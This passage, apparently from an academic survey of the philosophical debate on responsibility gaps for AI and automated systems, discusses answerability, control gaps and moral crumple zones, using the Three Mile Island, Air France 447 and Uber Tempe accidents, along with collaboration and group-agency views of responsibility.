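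He also suggests that victims might approach the people with the greatest responsibility first, but the ranking may depend on what causing something means. On one theory, it means transferring energy to it, and one of two assassins contributes more if his bullet alone would have killed the victim. On another, it means making a difference, and he contributes more if both bullets were needed, because the victim would have survived if he hadn't fired. Gong's test of who expected to benefit would be easier to apply, and it suits this purpose better than blame does.

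### Whether an answer is enough

Matthias and Sparrow asked who deserves blame. Kiener's lorry driver deserves none, and neither do Carol and Dan, so Kiener leaves the gap in blame open. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, he has found people to fill the gap in moral accountability but not the gap in culpability.

Kiener expects this objection. He says a responsibility gap exists only when responsibility is both missing and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but nobody needs to be, so there is no gap. He thinks that if people reliably answered to those they had harmed, we would need blame only where their answers revealed a fault. Anyone who still believes in the gap must explain what blame would add.

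Danaher could say that blame would give people something they want, and that denying it to them is risky. Kiener predicts that a practice of answering would sustain trust in technology, but he gives no evidence that it would satisfy people who want someone punished. So the charge that Kiener has changed the subject is fair with regard to blame. Whether that matters depends partly on how victims react, which philosophers can't settle by argument.

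*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of what happened to them. The lorry driver can tell the family nearly everything in a few sentences. A rejected loan applicant would probably want to know why the bank turned her down. The loan officer can say that she followed the score, and a tester at the vendor can say that he ran the tests he was given. A dozen such answers could be honest without explaining why the model scored her as it did. Kiener says that answering does not require a detailed report of what happened. This allows people to answer for systems they don't understand, but it also makes their answers less useful to the applicant.

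She would also have trouble knowing whom to ask. To know whether Carol had to answer for the crash, somebody had to establish that her fault was an idle backup and not a cause. A rejected applicant can't investigate a lending model that way. A long list of answerable people helps her only if one of them has the job of collecting the others' answers and passing them on. This is a reason to prefer a named person at the bank to volunteers who may not come forward.

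Abundance isn't unique to AI, either. The people who designed the lorry's brakes or planned the road could also meet Kiener's two conditions, since they contributed to the accident and had duties to guard against accidents. If Kiener is right, more people have always been answerable for ordinary accidents than were questioned about them. AI adds more contributors and makes it harder to find out which contributions mattered.

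### Whether the idea of a gap makes sense

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that no such case is possible:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do something impossible.
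3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. In a responsibility gap, blame would be fitting but impossible.
5. So there are no responsibility gaps.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends on a definition that many believers in the gap need not accept. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone would be unfair, not that it would be fitting. Da Silva's gap depends on how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear, and people can easily feel this way without support from any theory. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that gaps can usefully be understood in other ways, and that they are arguing only about actual shortfalls in responsibility.

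Step 2 is also open to challenge. Gardner holds that when it is too late to act on a reason, it remains a reason to do the next best thing. Someone could similarly argue that the reason to blame somebody for a massacre remains a reason to hold an inquiry, even if nobody turns out to be to blame.

Himmelreich's definition avoids the contradiction in another way. He says there is a gap when nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison "the anthropomorphic mistake". They say that if a machine has no moral agency, we should compare it with a young child, and we don't think blame is missing when a young child does damage. But we may ask who was supposed to be watching the child, and they ask the same about machines.

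Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook the possibility that the harm was blameless or that somebody is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is to blame for getting into the car. Someone other than the person who did the harm can also be indirectly to blame, such as a saboteur who tampers with another driver's car. For machines, they look for indirect blame among what they call enablers, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a mechanical failure injures a worker at an industrial plant. The people running the plant that day have an excuse, because the safety officers and facility managers were supposed to put the missing safety measures in place.

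Those who think there are always people to hold responsible also reject the fear that companies could use machines as a loophole. If a company sets up a machine to do wrong so that nobody will be to blame, the company is to blame for setting it up. That answers the worry about deliberate scheming, but a company that never looks closely at its machine is a harder case, because we would have to ask what it should have known.

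### Control gaps

If there is no missing blame, something else must explain why these machines worry people. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) had already suggested that people worry about the lack of control. In the later article, they say that an agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Today's machines don't have it, but engineers can build a machine to behave as if it did.

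An agent has a control gap if it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has one even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A machine can likewise have one for years before it causes an accident. A sober driver dazzled by the sun may kill somebody without having a control gap. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive people some weaknesses that we need not tolerate in a machine.

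When a machine still depends on an operator, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the two as one system. The bank would have a control gap if its loan officer had less control over the model than she ought to have. If an impossible quota is why she lacks that control, she has an excuse and the manager who set the quota is to blame. They regard blameless operators together with blameworthy enablers as a sign that an organisation probably has a control gap.

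Enablers have a duty to close such gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do so. The most ambitious is to give the machine full moral agency. A second is meaningful human control. At the bank, this would mean that the officer understood the model well enough to correct it and had time to do so. Wood (2025) similarly argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. The other two ways make the machine less dangerous, so it needs less control. Engineers can add safety barriers, such as software that stops sending refusals when one group's refusal rate jumps. Regulators can restrict where the machine operates, as they do when they keep drones away from built-up areas.

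An advantage of this approach is that it applies before anyone gets hurt, and a bank could start on it without first deciding whom to blame. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that being safer than a human may not be enough, but they don't say how to set the acceptable level of risk.

They also say that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. But that doesn't follow. A vendor and a bank could both follow the best methods available, and the model could still be more dangerous than anyone should accept, for a reason that nobody could have discovered. The machine would then have a control gap, and all its enablers would have an excuse. Whatever we call it, this is the kind of case Matthias described.

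Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, splits the concept into epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where control is not put where it belongs. The handbook chapter illustrates the first kind of difficulty with a man who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame, but he will never find out who did. According to the chapter, this is not a responsibility gap, because a culprit exists. Veluwenkamp would keep the word "gap" for cases like this and drop the claim that nobody is responsible.

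The split is useful in the bank case. Investigators could try to find out who knew about the refusals, and managers could give the officer the time and authority to question the model. But the split doesn't cover the case in which investigators learn all the facts and find nobody at fault.

### An older disagreement

This dispute is partly about words. Da Silva counts the ferry disaster of 1987 as a responsibility gap. According to the handbook chapter, it wasn't one, since several people were responsible and the difficulty was knowing who was responsible for what. The two accounts hardly differ on what happened on the ferry. Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, argue that the debate is partly about what the concept of responsibility contains. They would ask what we want the concept to do rather than what it already means.

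Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement to a 1962 essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson. People had commonly thought that certain facts about a person, such as whether she could have acted otherwise, settle whether she is responsible, and that others should blame her only if she is. On a common reading, Strawson argued the reverse, that people are responsible because others hold them responsible, through attitudes like resentment.

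Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by the language they use. They found that Sparrow and Heather Roff, who believe in the gap, start from capacities such as control and autonomy. So do Danaher, Himmelreich and Steven Kraaijeveld, whom they class as sceptics. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh also deny the gap, but they start from our practices. Tigard argues that these practices can adapt to new technology because they are flexible and include asking for answers as well as assigning blame. He therefore doesn't need to show that anyone controlled the machine, or even the risk. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and believes in the gap.

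Both starting points have difficulties. Young children would not become responsible for their mistakes if everyone began to blame them. Defenders of the practice view usually reply that an attitude such as blame must also be fitting, but they then have to explain what makes it fitting without simply appealing to control. Experiments in which people blame robots raise a similar problem. Tigard has to consider whether robots might really be responsible. Sparrow can dismiss the reaction as a mistake, but he has to explain why it is mistaken.

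The old dispute explains why Sparrow and Tigard seem to be arguing about different things. It doesn't explain why Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree. Both think responsibility requires control, but they differ on whether control over a risk is enough. Kiener is hard to place because his two conditions are facts about causes and duties, but he defends them by describing what people owe one another after a harm.

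The starting point could matter a good deal for the loan officer. If responsibility depends on control, we have to find out what she could have seen and stopped. If it depends on how people hold one another responsible, other people's reactions to her matter much more, and they may react most strongly to whoever was closest to the decision.

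## The view that blame falls on the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the operator closest to it, even if that operator had little control over the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the operator can protect the technology instead, because she takes the blame and the machine keeps its reputation for reliability. Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, two years before a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian and became a prominent new example.

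An accident fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone if journalists or officials treated the operator as the main cause, although she had only limited control over what happened. Their focus on her must also have drawn attention away from others, such as designers, managers and regulators, who may have had as much control or more. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, simply because of how people designed the system and divided up the work, whereas a company that deliberately pins a failure on a junior employee has found a scapegoat. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, though she thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and courts.

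### Three Mile Island

The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had automatic safety systems, all with backups. Early on 28 March 1979, several of them failed together. In Elish's account:

1. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit.
2. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency pumps started.
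3. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out.
4. Some of the emergency water could not get through, because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.
5. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

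The operators wrongly switched off the pumps because they had the wrong information. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. There was also no indicator showing that the test valves were closed, and the operators were dealing with many alarms at once.

Managers had contributed too. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but they chose not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves and record the tests in ways that saved time and money.

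Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated wrote that, "except for human failures", the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor. The commission also found "systemic" problems, and one of its main recommendations was to pay more attention to how people interact with control-room equipment. "Human failures" could include the failures of managers and designers, but Elish observes that people who speak of "human error" usually mean the operators' errors. In a documentary twenty years later, a journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

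He may have been right about the pumps. If so, the operators were a cause of the meltdown. But blame also requires knowledge, which they lacked because of how other people had designed the control room.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a harder case for Elish, because the pilots had enough information to save the aircraft. The Airbus A330 was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

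In an Airbus of this type, the pilots' controls send commands to a computer, which moves the aircraft's control surfaces. Normally the computer overrides any command that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep the aircraft up. If a sensor fails, the computer may switch to a mode called Alternate Law, which gives the pilots primary control but removes the stall protection.

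On Flight 447, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, and the aircraft went into Alternate Law. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots are trained to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, so the crew had time to do this. But they never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

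Automation had left the two junior pilots with little practice for this emergency. They had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where they spent more time monitoring the computer than flying by hand.

It also affected what they could perceive during the emergency. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. At one point, one pilot was pushing his stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither knew, because the sticks gave no physical feedback about the other pilot's movements.

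The French investigators concluded that the frozen tubes started the chain of events and that the crew's responses ultimately led to the crash. They also listed problems with training and the aircraft's feedback. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes. This aircraft still had the old ones.

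Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier Airbus, which said the computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". US regulations, meanwhile, make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer, but she objects that pilots now share control with software and still carry the responsibility alone.

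The Air France pilots had control in the sense that the right stick movements would have saved the aircraft. To say that their control was limited, Elish has to count poor preparation and confusing feedback as limits. That is reasonable, since an ability someone has never practised is not much use in an emergency. But it broadens the concept, because poor training can cause mistakes in any job, with or without a computer.

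### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, video from inside the car and phone records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

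| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
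| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

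The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. It also discarded the record of where an object had been whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object while she walked steadily across the road.

Uber had restricted emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard and let the operator take over. It did not alert her at the start of that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

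The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design disabled both whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

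While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed otherwise. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone and that the show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

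The NTSB also criticised Uber, whose self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's video before the crash.

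The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

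### Who faced charges

Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver. A year later, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, who was handling the case for Maricopa County, decided there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. According to Fortune (2019), she also said that the police should investigate Vasquez further. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family.

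Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Vasquez's lawyer argued that by putting her in the car without a second employee, Uber had made a crash a matter of time. He said "there's responsibility involving everybody here", including the state government, Uber, his client and Herzberg, according to 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash*.

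He asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) instead imposed three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The order left open whether the offence would finally count as a felony or a misdemeanour. LAist reported that the court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

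### When blaming the operator is fair

Elish defines a moral crumple zone as misplaced blame but gives no test for when blame is misplaced. The operators in all these cases made mistakes, so limited control and bad publicity alone do not show that anyone treated them unfairly.

One way to judge whether the operator is to blame is to ask whether another competent and conscientious person in the same position could easily have made the same mistake. At Three Mile Island, the answer is yes, since the instruments would have misled anyone who relied on them. The answer is less clear for Flight 447. It would help to know how other crews with similar training coped when their airspeed sensors froze. If most of them recovered, that would count against these pilots, but if many struggled, that would point to the training and the design.

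Vasquez does badly on this test because she knew that Uber prohibited phone use, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her best defence is that people are poor at watching a system that rarely fails, which Uber should have known. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop checking a machine because it usually works. But it also said that a long look she took at the console earlier in the trip was a clear example of deliberate distraction. Complacency may explain why using the phone felt safe to her, but it is a weaker excuse for watching television, if that is what she was doing, than for letting her mind wander.

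Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber had been complacent too. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times without a disaster, and Uber had stopped putting a second employee in the car partly because testing was going so well. Uber's managers also had more power to reduce the risk than she did. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It could presumably have taken at least some of these precautions earlier.

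The evidence from Tempe therefore supports the complaint that Uber received too little blame better than the complaint that Vasquez received too much. Elish's metaphor makes the two complaints hard to separate, because any force a crumple zone absorbs does not reach the rest of the car. But blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another, just as Kiener's two assassins each answer for the whole death. Vasquez could be fully to blame for her inattention even if Uber's managers were fully to blame for relying on one unsupervised person.

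An organisation can be careless without committing a crime, so the absence of charges against Uber does not show that its managers behaved well. Vasquez was the only one prosecuted, but she did not shield the company completely. Uber paid a settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and received detailed public criticism from a federal agency.

### How common the pattern is

Elish chose famous accidents in which people blamed the operators, so her cases can show that the pattern exists but not how often it occurs. She illustrates the press coverage of each accident with a few headlines and articles but does not count how many outlets blamed whom. She calls the moral crumple zone a "provocation" and says not every automated system has one.

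Her counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine. Investigators and newspapers blamed its overdoses on the software, not the technicians. She suggests two reasons. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients reported pain. She infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

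If that is right, good investigations should shift blame away from operators, but in Tempe they shifted little of it. The NTSB described the software failures two months after the crash and the company's failings in November 2019, yet prosecutors charged only Vasquez the following year. This may be because the first impression lasted or because the evidence against her was strong, and one case isn't enough to tell.

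To estimate how common the pattern is, researchers would need a sample of accidents chosen without regard to whom people blamed. They could then judge how much control each operator had and compare that with the blame the operator received. The sample would have to include obscure accidents, because Elish expects publicity to make the problem worse. Psychologists have instead run experiments on whom people blame. The evidence from legal cases is mixed. LAist reports that prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people, but a jury in a different Autopilot case put part of the fault on Tesla.

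Elish also suggests that people outside the system can become crumple zones. Other drivers often ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars and took the blame. She thinks Google's cars may have driven more cautiously than those drivers expected, in which case both sides contributed to the crashes. Uber's test cars were also often hit from behind. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But rear-end crashes are common in ordinary traffic too, so these numbers mean little without a comparison with human drivers on the same roads.

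### Misplaced, not missing

Elish and Matthias both worry about operators who can't control the machines they are supposed to supervise. Matthias thinks it is unfair to blame these operators, and that sometimes no one is responsible. Elish describes what happens when people blame them anyway, and thinks responsibility is then assigned to the wrong person.

Both views can be true of the same accident. Elish writes that operators may "absorb" responsibility when gaps in accountability arise, which resembles Danaher's fear of scapegoating. But her cases don't require a gap in Matthias's sense. The managers at Three Mile Island kept the reactor running with a pipe they knew was faulty, and Uber's managers had cameras they seldom checked. Ordinary ideas of carelessness cover both cases, without any new theory of responsibility for machines.

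The views also lead to different remedies. Someone who believes responsibility is missing may want a commander or an executive to accept it in advance. If it is misplaced, investigators should first look at the people who designed the operator's job and decide whether anyone could have done that job well. Blaming only the operator can also leave the danger in place. If the bank in the earlier example dismissed its loan officer and changed nothing else, her replacement would work with the same model and quota.

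Elish thinks the rules for approving technology help put blame in the wrong place. Under US certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system that has failed. Much of the trouble on Flight 447 arose from how the crew and the computer interacted, which no certificate covered. She asks how regulators could change certification to account for this interaction, which would mean assessing the human and the machine together.

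## The view that the human and the machine should be judged as one unit

If regulators could assess a pilot and an autopilot together before an accident, perhaps people could also judge them together afterwards. Kropp and Renner, who write about automation in healthcare, argue that a robot can act only with the people who deploy and maintain it, and that those people can't do this work without it. On that view, there may be no answer to how much of a refused loan was the loan officer's doing, just as there is no answer to how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. But philosophers who judge the human and the machine as one unit disagree about how large that unit is. It could be one driver and one car, a company, or an entire society.

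### A partnership with a human in charge

In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google said that it bore some responsibility. In May a Tesla on Autopilot collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla. The company replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that both answers can make sense, because such cars don't act alone. He distinguishes several kinds of agency:

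| Kind of agency | What it requires | Does an automated car have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings | Yes |
| Principled | Pursuing the goal within rules | Yes, it follows traffic rules |
| Supervised and deferential | Doing so while somebody can stop it or take over | Yes |
| Responsible | Understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct in reply | No |

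Someone under supervision can act alone. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting alone, because playing was her idea. But Nyholm says that if her parents tell her to rake leaves and check that she does it properly, they are all working together, even if she does most of the raking. An automated car is like the child with the rake, because its passenger chooses the destination and designers and lawmakers choose the rules.

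When such a partnership does harm, Nyholm looks for the partner who directs it and is capable of being responsible. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun.

To find the human in charge of a machine, Nyholm asks who supervises it, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and job roles matter too. These criteria suggest that the engineers who monitored and updated the Google car were in charge of it. They don't identify one person in charge of the lending model, because the officer, the bank's managers and the vendor each have only part of the knowledge and control. He calls such cases very difficult and doesn't try to settle them.

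He is also quick to accept Tesla's answer. In his version of the case, the driver is supervising the car and would take over if necessary. The operators Elish describes were also supposed to supervise a machine and take over, but they were often badly placed to do it. A driver's formal power to take over therefore doesn't show that the driver could have used it in time.

Nyholm says that if people could no longer stop or update a machine, it would not be collaborating with them, and a real responsibility gap could appear.

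### Whether a machine can be a partner

Two friends on a walk are doing something together, while two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not. Philosophers of action usually say that the friends have a shared intention. According to Michael Bratman, Anna and Ben have one only if:

1. Each intends that the two of them go for a walk.
2. Each intends this to happen because of both their intentions, and through plans that fit together.
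3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

An automated car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to reach an address. Neither has to intend that they make the journey together. Adding a chain of command doesn't solve this problem, because giving orders to a partner still requires a shared activity. Other theories set conditions that are harder for machines to meet. Margaret Gilbert thinks people who act together take on obligations to each other, which a machine without moral agency can't do. John Searle thinks the ability to intend something as a "we" is a biological feature.

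Nyholm could drop the word "collaboration" and keep most of his conclusions. People use guard dogs as instruments, even though the dogs pursue goals and obey commands. A breeder must train a dog properly and warn the buyer of its dangers, and a handler must not take it where it is likely to attack bystanders. If either neglects these duties and the dog bites someone as a result, we blame the person who neglected them. The vendor and the bank would have similar duties, which should be stricter because people have more control over software than over dogs.

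The objection is weaker against a system that makes plans with its user. If an AI system discussed a task with a doctor and revised its part when she changed hers, it would come much closer to meeting Bratman's conditions than a car does. This assumes that having an intention depends only on how a system's internal states work.

A bolder proposal would give some machines a share of the responsibility. It starts with unequal human partners, such as a driving instructor and a pupil. We hold the instructor more responsible, partly because she is better at foreseeing danger and intervening. A driving-assistance system that replaced her might also have more control than the pupil, because it could process data faster. At present we hold only the humans responsible, because we treat every machine as a tool. The proposal is to reconsider this practice where a person and a machine can both intervene.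 A program that only gives advice would remain a tool, so the bank's model would bear no responsibility for files that the officer decides herself.

But being blameworthy takes more than speed and foresight. The instructor also understands why it is wrong to endanger a cyclist, and she can answer for her decisions. A machine can't suffer from punishment, and it seems to become a tool again as soon as somebody switches it off. Compulsory insurance for the machine could compensate victims, but people would have to pay for it.

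### The company as a model

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems with organisations. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List argues that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. But acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. When workers go on strike, he says, the individual workers are still the agents.

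The loan officer and the model do not obviously pass this test, because we can explain the refusals by the bank's goals and how it organises its work. List's comparison therefore gives better support for judging the bank as a unit than for judging the pair as one. Philosophers are still discussing mixed groups. In the title of his talk at a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox asked whether a "Mixed Human-AI Group Agent" can be blameworthy.

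List argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgments and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. He thinks some companies qualify because they have procedures for deciding what is permissible, such as ethics committees and compliance departments. Holding the ferry company itself responsible for the 1987 disaster might therefore have closed the gap that Da Silva describes. List adds that we can't hold something responsible just because a gap would otherwise remain, since the same reasoning would allow us to hold hurricanes responsible.

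List believed in 2021 that AI systems did not yet meet these conditions but could in principle. One might object that a company responds to moral reasons only because its employees do, and that a machine has no employees. List replies that the whole must be able to respond to reasons, but that how it does so doesn't matter.

Until machines qualify, List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if legal representatives took full responsibility for them. Nobody could then escape liability by saying that "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral machines is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.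 For example, a contract could make the bank pay, but whether the bank deserved blame would depend on how it had chosen and checked the model.

All this assumes that organisations are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups exist, and contrasts group agency with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, of how individuals synchronise their intentions. If only individuals act, blaming the bank is shorthand for blaming people in it, and we still have to identify which people are responsible.

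### Many hands or one collective

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI's responsibility gap is really one of two older problems. An earlier outline, Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), sorts the possibilities by what kind of agent an AI system is:

- If it is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should understand it through the idea of a responsible collective.
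- If it is a moral agent that can't be responsible, we have the problem of many hands.
- If it is not a moral agent at all, we again have the problem of many hands.

Neither problem is unique to AI. AIhub attributes the idea of many hands to Dennis Thompson, and Da Silva finds responsibility gaps discussed in debates about governments and companies as well as technology. Llorca Albareda accepts that AI makes some difference, because it gives people new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and because AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

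The dilemma fits the bank case well. If the model can't be responsible, investigators must deal with the officer, the manager and the vendor's staff, much as they would after a ferry disaster. But the dilemma doesn't cover every case that worried Matthias. A programmer might build a learning system alone, test it with reasonable care and use it herself, and the system might then injure a neighbour in a way that nobody could have predicted. No organisation is involved, and we can still disagree about whether this is a responsibility gap or merely an accident.

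### Sharing out what is missing

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

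This case shows the appeal of judging human and machine as a unit. The radiologist alone would have been right about this patient, but if he always trusted himself over the system, he might misdiagnose more patients overall. It makes sense to ask which way of working together produces the fewest mistakes, and that may not be always deferring to the system. Lang and colleagues mention a Google system for reading mammograms that outperformed US radiologists on average but missed a cancer that all six radiologists in a test found.

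Nyholm argued in 2017 that collaboration helps to show why the human is responsible. In this paper, he and his co-authors write that collaboration seems to be the very reason the human should not receive full blame. The two cases may differ because a driver is supposed to correct the car's mistakes, whereas the radiologist has good reason to think the system is more reliable than his own judgment.

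Lang and colleagues accept that opaque systems leave some responsibility unassigned, and want the people involved to take it on voluntarily. Clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining recommendations to patients and answering for past harm, and developers and their companies for anticipating errors and keeping them from recurring. After the patient's death, the radiologist might explain that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and apologise. The hospital might help with the costs, and the developers would use the error to improve the system.

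The people who built or used the system don't deserve blame for the misdiagnosis. But they chose to build or use a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect, so Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong, though not blameworthy, for them to refuse responsibility. This plan is more definite than Kiener's call for people to take responsibility voluntarily, because it specifies what each party should volunteer to take responsibility for.

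The proposal is little help when someone declines to take responsibility. If refusing isn't blameworthy, a hospital can't easily shame a developer into fixing an error. Lang and colleagues also say that nobody can find out why an opaque system misread a particular scan or instruct it not to do so again. Developers could therefore promise to improve its average accuracy, but not to prevent that mistake. The proposal covers only healthcare, though Lang and colleagues think it might also work in armies, which have clear organisational structures. They think it may be less plausible for self-driving cars.

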